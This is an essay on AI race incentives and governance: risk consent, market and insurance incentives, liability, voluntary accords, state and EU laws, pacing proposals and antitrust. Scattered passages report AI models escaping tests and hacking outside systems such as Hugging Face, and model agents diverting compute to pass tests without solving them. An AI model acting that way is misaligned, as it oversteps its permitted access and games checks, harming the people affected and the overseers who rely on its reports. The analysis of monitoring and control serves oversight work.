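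Their other, more damaging objection is that someone who thought both a race and a Chinese victory would be terrible ought at least to propose a treaty. Amodei now partly meets this standard. He wants talks with China on AI safety alongside limits on selling it advanced chips, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Bessent's statement left no room for such a deal.

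Häggström answers the "but China" argument for continuing by saying that China's leaders are unlikely to be any keener than America's to destroy the world. That is a good reason to think they might accept a limit, but it doesn't guarantee that they would keep to it. Bostrom thinks that if neither country were ahead, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres were idle. He also warns that either side might cheat.

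Without an agreement, the case for racing depends on comparing two dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down for a year would reduce the chance of extinction from 20% to 15% but raise the chance of China winning from 10% to 30%. Slowing down would then be worthwhile unless a Chinese victory was more than a quarter as bad as extinction, a threshold equivalent to roughly two billion deaths. Intelligence about China's progress could improve the estimates of the odds, but how bad it would be to live under another country's dominance is partly a moral judgement. The claim that "nothing else matters" also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its own AI.

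### Risking other people's lives

Häggström argues that AI companies are taking a risk with eight billion people and have asked hardly any of them. He compares this to a taxi driver who is carrying a family when a bridge starts to lift, and who offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse, but the driver, unlike the companies, asked them first.

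An AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and nobody knows the real odds, but that uncertainty doesn't obviously favour the builders. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bridge seriously failing over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of the risk from AI, 10% to 25%, is at least 10,000 times higher, and they think a company attempting something for the first time is likely to have guessed too low. Amodei has replied to such critics that people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat theories about it turn out wrong. Häggström responds that a builder with better evidence should publish the reasoning, and that companies should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model.

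Even if everybody agreed on the odds, it would still be unclear how much risk is acceptable. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other threats. Häggström declines to name a limit of his own, but warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model, because after 35 releases at 2% each, extinction would be more likely than not.

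Doctors need each patient's consent, but Häggström accepts that this rule can't work for a technology that affects everyone, because one person's refusal would stop it. He asks instead for democratic consent, and in his reply to Bostrom he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could hold such a vote. National elections fought over AI would be more practical, though voters in the United States would still be deciding for people in India and Nigeria.

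Supporters of speed can answer that delay also harms people without their consent. If AI could prevent most deaths, a year's pause would let tens of millions of people die. Whether that is comparable to killing people in a disaster depends on whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which measuring risk can't settle. Glover doubts that it is worse. People who think it is can hold a company to a stricter standard for the disasters it might cause than for the cures it might delay.

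Amodei has written that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slowing down would allow more time for public debate. But he also thinks stopping would be undesirable. In his account, the public would help decide how carefully companies build AI after the companies had decided on their own to build it.

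## Customers, liability and insurance as reasons for caution

People who had no say in whether AI companies build their models can still make carelessness expensive by buying from a competitor or suing. How well this works depends mostly on who suffers the harm and whether they could have foreseen it.

### Harms that customers notice

Trout sorts accidents by their size and by whether the victims are the company's customers. His examples for AI are roughly these:

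| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and comes to minor harm | A model reproduces somebody else's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a client's main platform and causes a widespread shutdown | A model copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

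Profit gives a company a good reason to prevent accidents that harm its customers. A business that loses data because of a faulty model can switch to a competitor, so the developer wants to fix the fault whether or not anyone sues. But according to Trout's review of the economics, companies take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Customers soon notice a data leak or an offensive answer, but they have almost no way of telling whether a model is concealing its objectives.

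Outsiders can't pressure a company by withholding purchases, because they don't buy from it. In December 2025, Trout gave the example of a model escaping from a test. The following summer, OpenAI's models did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have prevented the break-in by choosing a different supplier.

### One provider and several competing firms

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically analyses a market in which one company provides an AI model and several competing firms build products on it. For example, travel agencies might use the same model to answer customers' questions, and suffer if it gives bad legal advice about cancellations.

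The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety training and k is the firm's own, both measured in training examples. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general examples suit a particular firm less well than its own do. Training can reduce the costs in b, such as fines and lost reputation, at a speed set by β. It can't reduce the costs in a.

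Each firm adds training until the total, k + n^ρ, reaches a target. If the provider does more, the firms do correspondingly less, so the total changes only when the provider exceeds the target by itself.

Tsoy finds that competing firms set this target higher than they would if they were maximising the whole industry's profit. A safer firm has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The firm counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they are only a transfer. With moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, his formulas give:

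| The firms' safety target, compared with | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| The level that maximises industry profit | 15% higher | 53% higher |
| The level that is best for the companies and their customers together | 13% lower | 3% lower |

However, each of the five firms sets a target 17% lower than each of the two would, because a firm that sells less gains less from reducing its cost per sale. Competition therefore raises safety here only compared with what a cartel would choose in the same market.

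The provider pays for training before it negotiates fees, so if both sides bargain equally well, it keeps only half of what its safety work is worth to the firms. If ρ is also 0.5 and the subscription fee is flat, the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximise everyone's joint profit. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately.

If the provider does too little safety training but the firms do some themselves, the products are no less safe, but safety costs more because every firm has to make up the same gap. If the firms do none, the products' safety depends entirely on the provider, which may do too little if its bargaining position is weak.

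### Why other models find the opposite

In most of the race models, competition lowers safety because firms gain by finishing first and others bear part of the harm. In Tsoy's model, firms get no reward for speed and pay for their own accidents. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so his results don't contradict the race models.

Competition can make a company more careful about some risks and less careful about others. It gives OpenAI a reason to stop its models lying to customers, since a business can compare them with Claude in an afternoon. It also gives OpenAI a reason to cut short a long study of whether the next model could escape human control, because no customer would see the result. Trout argues that frontier AI companies neglect such forward-looking research, partly because it is expensive at the start and rivals can use the findings for free.

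Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm takes too little care if it mainly fears going broke from poor sales, but may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears being ruined by an accident.

### Whether prices can discipline AI agents

Pinter also uses his model to ask whether markets could restrain AI agents themselves. In the model, agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. An agent values its score on such a task, but it also values its owner's profit.

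If all agents divert more capacity from useful work, companies produce less and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to go back to it. Pinter calls this price discipline.

Diversion also makes an economy-wide disaster more likely. Such a disaster would reduce profits but not the agent's test score, so useful work becomes less attractive to the agent as the danger grows. This effect weakens price discipline and can outweigh it.

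Pinter shows that if the chance of disaster is fixed, the economy has only one equilibrium, meaning a level of diversion that sustains itself. If the chance depends on how much the agents divert, there may be several. In one numerical example, the equilibria are at about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity, though a small disturbance would tend to move the economy away from the middle one. The same agents, with the same goals, could end up at the lowest level, where his formula gives a chance of disaster of about 14%, or at the highest, where it is almost 99%.

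Checking the agents' work more closely does not necessarily help. If every company does this, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the improvement. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off.

To get a sense of the real numbers, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values. Their central answers implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. The discipline also depends on the agent caring about profit, because an agent that cared only about its own task would ignore wages.

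### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so victims do not have to prove what proper care would have been. But strict liability would not stop the hypothetical firm described earlier, which has $1 trillion to lose and expects to gain $10 billion from a launch with a 0.1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm.

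Compulsory insurance could change that, because the firm would have to pay for the risk in advance. If the premium only just covers the expected claims, the calculation becomes:

| | No insurance | $20 billion of cover | $20 trillion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from launching | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Premium | None | $0.02 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss of the firm's own assets | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
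| Balance | +$9 billion | +$8.98 billion | −$11 billion |

The firm would cancel the launch if it had to buy more than about $9 trillion of insurance. If customers stood to gain $60 billion, cancelling would be a loss to society, but the firm could try to charge them $11 billion more and launch anyway.

The larger policy would also make it worthwhile for the firm to spend $5 billion on testing that halves the risk, because an insurer covering $20 trillion could then reduce the premium by $10 billion. The insurer could do this only if it could tell that the testing had worked. Otherwise the firm would have no more reason to test than before, an example of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care.

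Tsoy shows that if lawmakers only divide existing liability between an AI provider and the business that uses its model, the provider raises its fees and invests the same amount in safety. New liability, for harm that nobody pays for now, does increase that investment if training can prevent most of the harm. If training can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits and may even reduce safety work.

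### Damages for near misses

In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts make a company pay extra damages for a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. The extra damages would stand in for those that courts could not collect after a catastrophe, because no company could pay them.

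In the invented example, the firm could never pay for $49 trillion of the harm, which at a 0.1% risk comes to an expected $49 billion per launch. Suppose each launch also has a 10% chance of a near miss. Damages of $490 billion per near miss would then add the missing $49 billion to the firm's expected costs, and the firm could afford them. If the chance of a near miss were 1%, the damages would have to be $4.9 trillion, and the firm would go bankrupt long before paying them in full. The method therefore works fully only if near misses are at least 49 times as common as catastrophes.

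A court would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, and the two sides' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand. American judges also have limited freedom to award such sums, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm would rarely be constitutional, and the actual harm in a near miss is small by definition. A company that expected a huge penalty would also have a strong reason to hide its near misses, which other developers badly need to hear about.

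### Who could provide the cover

No insurer could sell a $20 trillion policy. Trout thinks any one company could buy at most $20 billion of coverage, and all American property and casualty insurers together hold only about $1.1 trillion more than they owe. Governments can support insurers, as the United States has done for nuclear power and terrorism, but Trout notes that those schemes charge more or less flat rates, so buyers save little by being careful. He has suggested elsewhere that a government could charge AI companies according to their risk. He acknowledges that for extinction this charge would really be a tax, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

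Trout still thinks compulsory insurance could make frontier AI safer, mainly through what insurers do besides charging premiums. At a 0.1% risk, the premium for $20 billion of cover would be about $20 million, a very small expense for a frontier AI company. But an insurer can also inspect a company, write a safety code, pay for research or refuse to sell a policy. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the ratings. Insurers also have no financial stake in which of their customers wins the AI race.

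He recommends a narrow requirement covering only catastrophic risks, with one specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each developer would then pay for the others' disasters and want to know how careful they were. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. He expects insurance to set a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal one, and he thinks fair premiums alone would not reduce the reward for being first.

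Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund his research. His plan also depends on an insurer's willingness to refuse a customer that might account for a fifth of its business.

### What insurers are doing now

For now, many insurers are trying to take on less AI risk. Ordinary business policies used to cover AI accidents by default because they didn't mention AI, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this worries insurers because they have little history from which to set a price, and because one mistake can lead to thousands of identical claims. For example, a badly adjusted AI vision system can pass an entire faulty production run before anyone notices.

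In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for American liability insurance, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer Berkley wrote an exclusion that it labelled "absolute", according to Jones Day (2026).

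It isn't yet clear how many policies will contain these exclusions. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected "rapid adoption" in most kinds of cover. But in September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Some British insurers, by contrast, now cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

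The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. In Tsoy's model, a business that has to pay for its own accidents invests more in preventing them, so exclusions could make ordinary AI products safer. They could also slow the spread of AI, as Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Exclusions also leave victims worse off if the business that harmed them can't pay.

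Anthropic told investors in October that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for insurers to cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports that insurance did not cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors whose books Anthropic had copied from pirate libraries. The settlement shows that outsiders can sometimes make an AI company pay, though the amount is only about eight days' revenue at Anthropic's recent rate of sales.

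### Lawsuits and bills

Courts and lawmakers are gradually extending product liability law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company later settled. A revised European Union directive makes producers strictly liable for injuries from defective software, including AI, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability law for AI.

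These measures help a person who can show an injury and name a company that is still able to pay. They do little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible. A group of nonprofits tried a different approach on 12 November 2026 by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking to Halt Frontier AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports that they want the court to block further development. Such an order would bind a company even if it could not pay damages, and because the suit names several rivals, none of them would have to stop alone.

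## Rules on speed, outside checks and agreements between firms

If the nonprofits win their lawsuit, a court could stop five rivals at once. Companies and governments have so far preferred gentler methods. Most of these make a company more careful or more open about what it is building, but very few reduce what it gains by moving fast.

### Two voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

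1. **Internal controls** that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, during training as well as after release, and keep it from hacking into outside systems.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone has fixed the problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** who checks the controls independently.
4. **An independent committee of the board** that hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

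The fourth layer could help when executives ignore a warning, because directors who hear directly from the safety team do not have to rely on those executives to pass it on. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

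Nobody enforces the accord. It sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which might matter to one that wants federal contracts. The text leaves open the possibility of making the four layers law. Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

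On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reported that the call promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts could be useful even without enforcement, because a company that learns how a rival's model escaped can look for the same fault in its own. But the signers set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the words "where appropriate" leave companies plenty of room to refuse a test.

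### What audits leave unchanged

An audit can make a company more careful without giving it any reason to slow down. Gan applied his model of the AI race to the White House accord and concluded that the race would continue at the same pace, because each company would gain as much as before by arriving early. In his worked example, a racing firm under the four layers would still wait another month only if doing so reduced the hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points.

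Audits might still reduce the danger by making safety research more productive. Gan tested this by assuming that each month of safety research produced a quarter more knowledge. If the firms kept their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because the danger is lower, they would raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing, and the chance would fall only to 66%. In the cases he calculated, this speedup cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

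In the model, firms would not keep a voluntary promise about speed either. If they all kept to the best common pace, one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 points. A firm choosing for itself would accept that delay only for a much larger reduction, so each would gain by speeding up again.

These conclusions depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. His firms cannot react to one another, so an auditor's report that a rival has slowed makes no difference to them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and such a report could help sustain restraint. Gan also acknowledges that he does not measure the monitoring itself. An audit that stopped a model from escaping during a test would make people safer, but his numbers don't include that benefit. His main point still holds, because a company that passes every audit can still win by being first.

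### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September, Amodei proposed three steps, sorted partly by how many others have to take part:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company lets in an outside team, such as METR, which checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
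3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which it could take without anybody's agreement.

On 30 November, Amodei followed this with five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises the principles and the steps that Anthropic has taken by itself:

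| | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Already publishes risk reports under its own policy |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release | Paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
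| Embedded evaluators | Access for evaluators at every frontier company | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build the next one | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability unless safety and security have kept up | Delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks |

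Parekh lists no step that would let an outsider block one of Anthropic's models. Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can drop them. This matters because, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm's restraint slows its rivals only if those rivals believe it will last. Rivals would probably find moving staff more convincing than announcing a date. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees from building capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

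The difference between 14 days and 90 makes commercial sense. If Anthropic were one of three evenly matched firms in Gan's worked example, delaying everything by six weeks would reduce its chance of winning from 33% to 31%. A 90-day delay would reduce it to about 29%, and the company might face another delay with each new model. If all three firms waited 90 days, their chances would not change. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not punish even the shorter delay at first.

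Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to the September essay by asking whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down. An equal delay for everyone would keep the leader in front. The November principles partly address his objection, because they would let the government, or testers it licenses, block a model. The fifth principle could hurt Anthropic, since a limit on capability restricts the leading company first and lets the others catch up.

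### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Parekh believes that no other head of a frontier company has proposed such a limit.

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much the newest model speeds up research. Suppose a company has just finished a better model but must keep using its old one for research until the waiting period ends. With the old model, it would need 100 days (an invented figure) to build the next one.

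| Waiting period | Days needed if the better model makes research 25% faster | Days needed if it makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 |
| 14 days | 83 | 23 |
| 60 days | 92 | 64 |
| 90 days | 98 | 91 |

Even the longest wait delays the work by less than three weeks while AI is only a moderate help to researchers, but the same wait makes the work take nine times as long if AI becomes an enormous help. A fixed waiting period therefore slows a company most in the situation Amodei fears. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would slow a company much less, since the company could still produce a new model about every three weeks.

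This also answers part of the sceptics' case. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't see the cause for concern and expects AI to continue progressing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, has complained that the big companies are all joining a "hype train". If they are right, newer models will speed up research only a little, so the rule won't slow it much. Customers would also lose less than under a general slowdown, because a company could still sell the new model while it waited.

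Companies could get round the rule in at least two ways. It would apply only to a "significantly" more capable model, so a company might make many small improvements and claim that none of them counted. Anthropic's version lets staff use the new model immediately for safety and security work, and some discoveries about how to control a model also help make it more capable. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell whether it was cheating.

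### The laws in force

Nothing in American or European law limits how fast a company may develop AI. Three laws do turn some of the companies' voluntary practices into duties:

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The office must hear about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.
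- **New York's RAISE Act**, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

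The penalties differ greatly in size. A fine of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at their recent rate. A fine of 3% of a year's sales at that rate would be about $2 billion, enough to change what a company does if it expects to be caught. The power to withdraw a model from the European market might deter it even more.

SB 53 addresses the problem of breakable pledges by making it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework. But the company still writes the framework and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows a change like Anthropic's in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. It may even discourage ambitious promises, since companies can be fined for breaking them.

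New York legislators went further in June 2025, when they passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban before she signed the act that December. The final law will mainly give officials and the public more information.

The European law comes closest to controlling releases. It is less suited to the danger Amodei describes, because its duties apply mostly to models that companies offer in Europe. The Commission would find it much harder to regulate a model that a company in San Francisco keeps to itself and uses to build a successor.

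The United States has no equivalent federal law. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The administration has been hostile to state rules, and in December 2025 it issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Amodei wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to. A federal law that overrode state laws and required little would leave the companies with fewer duties than they have now.

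### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Without a law on speed, the companies could try to agree on a limit themselves. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint delay of new models could look like a restriction of output, since customers would wait longer for a better product.

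Firms that agree to limit competition may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody could defend such an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI leaders who say that competition forces them to cut corners make a rather similar argument.

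Companies can be sued for coordinating a slowdown, and a plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on 21 September that a new suit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of their paying subscribers. Nine days earlier, their leaders had supported pacing within hours of one another. A plaintiff can use such statements as evidence, even though supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one.

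AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

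Ferguson's suspicion makes most sense when companies want both an exemption and regulation. With only an exemption, the leaders could wait together, but a newcomer outside the agreement could use the time to catch up. Regulations that were expensive for newcomers would remove that threat. A regulator could reduce the danger by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as SB 53 mostly does.

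People disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption. Sharing a technique for detecting deceptive models is probably legally safe, but agreeing on a release date is much riskier. Gan points to federal guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically. He thinks the law could reasonably treat agreements about research pace and safety differently from those about price or output, though he adds that this doesn't prove an exemption would be harmless. In his model, a common rule gives customers more computing power on today's AI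 models but makes them wait for better ones. Because his model doesn't include prices, it can't show whether customers would be better off.

The government could remove the legal risk in several ways:

- **Advance clearance.** Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A favourable reply is reassuring, but it doesn't stop customers from suing.
- **A supervised exemption.** The Defense Production Act already gives companies a legal defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that federal officials sponsor and monitor. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could write something similar for AI that covered pace and excluded price.
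- **A limit set by law.** Companies that obey the same statute don't have to agree on anything. They may also lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint appeals to the government since 1961.

A legal limit would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, so it is the only one of these measures that fully removes the fear that a domestic rival will press ahead. Congress would have to be willing to pass one, and the president has said that AI firms should police themselves.

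### Checking that rivals have slowed down

Even a legal limit leaves each company with a reason to cheat, because getting ahead in secret still improves its chances of winning. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that hid its new capabilities for a year gained a six-month lead. If evaluators report every month, the lead is only about two weeks.

In Gan's contest among three firms, the six-month lead would raise a cheating firm's chance of winning from 33% to 44%, while the two-week lead would raise it only to 34%. The two models make different assumptions, so combining them gives only a rough estimate. But it suggests that frequent reports could remove most of the reward for cheating, even if a firm hid something for a few weeks.

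Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to sustain restraint, but that they may still race even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can move.

What evaluators have to look for depends on the rule:

- **A cap on computing power.** This is the easiest to check, since large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and they leave records. But researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed cap becomes looser over time.
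- **A waiting period.** Evaluators need internal logs that show which model did which piece of research. Nothing would be visible from outside.
- **A limit on capability research.** This is the rule in Gan's model. Evaluators would have to decide whether each experiment served capability or safety, and many serve both.
- **A limit on capability.** Evaluators would have to test unreleased models, and a test can miss an ability that a model has.

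Evaluators also need some independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisors away, but Anthropic invited its evaluators in and could presumably ask them to leave. METR lost its technical contact at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, when the company dismissed him. A law could give evaluators a right of access and let someone other than the company choose and pay them.

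Evaluators would have to be careful about what they passed on, because rivals can break competition law by exchanging sensitive plans, and companies don't want competitors to learn their methods. An evaluator could avoid both problems by reporting only whether a company had kept within the limit.

An American law can't put evaluators inside Chinese companies. Amodei estimates, according to Parekh, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Yet he hopes that slowing down could allow "an extra year or two" for work on alignment. A delay of that length in the United States alone could use up the whole lead. He proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with it, but these aims conflict to some extent, since a country denied chips may be less willing to accept inspectors. The objection about foreign rivals is much weaker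 against a six-week delay, a 90-day wait or a duty to admit evaluators.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Incentive it affects | Status in early December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Makes warnings harder for executives to ignore | Signed by six companies, voluntary | No penalties and no limit on speed |
| Paris Call | Encourages companies to share alerts about incidents | Signed by ten companies and six countries, voluntary | Google, Meta, the United States and China are outside it |
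| Anthropic's own steps | Give rivals less reason to fear a secret sprint | Under way | Anthropic can reverse them |
| SB 53 | Makes it costly to ignore a published framework | In force | Small fines, and companies write their own frameworks |
| RAISE Act | Makes it costly to hide an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 | Small fines, and no ban on dangerous releases |
| EU AI Act | Makes neglecting serious risks expensive | In force, with fines possible since August | Weak hold on models kept for internal use |
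| Amodei's proposed law | Reduces the gain from using AI to speed up AI research, and from racing generally | Proposed | Needs Congress, and doesn't bind foreign rivals |
| Agreement between companies to slow down | Removes the fear that a rival will press ahead | No exemption granted | May be illegal, and hard to verify |
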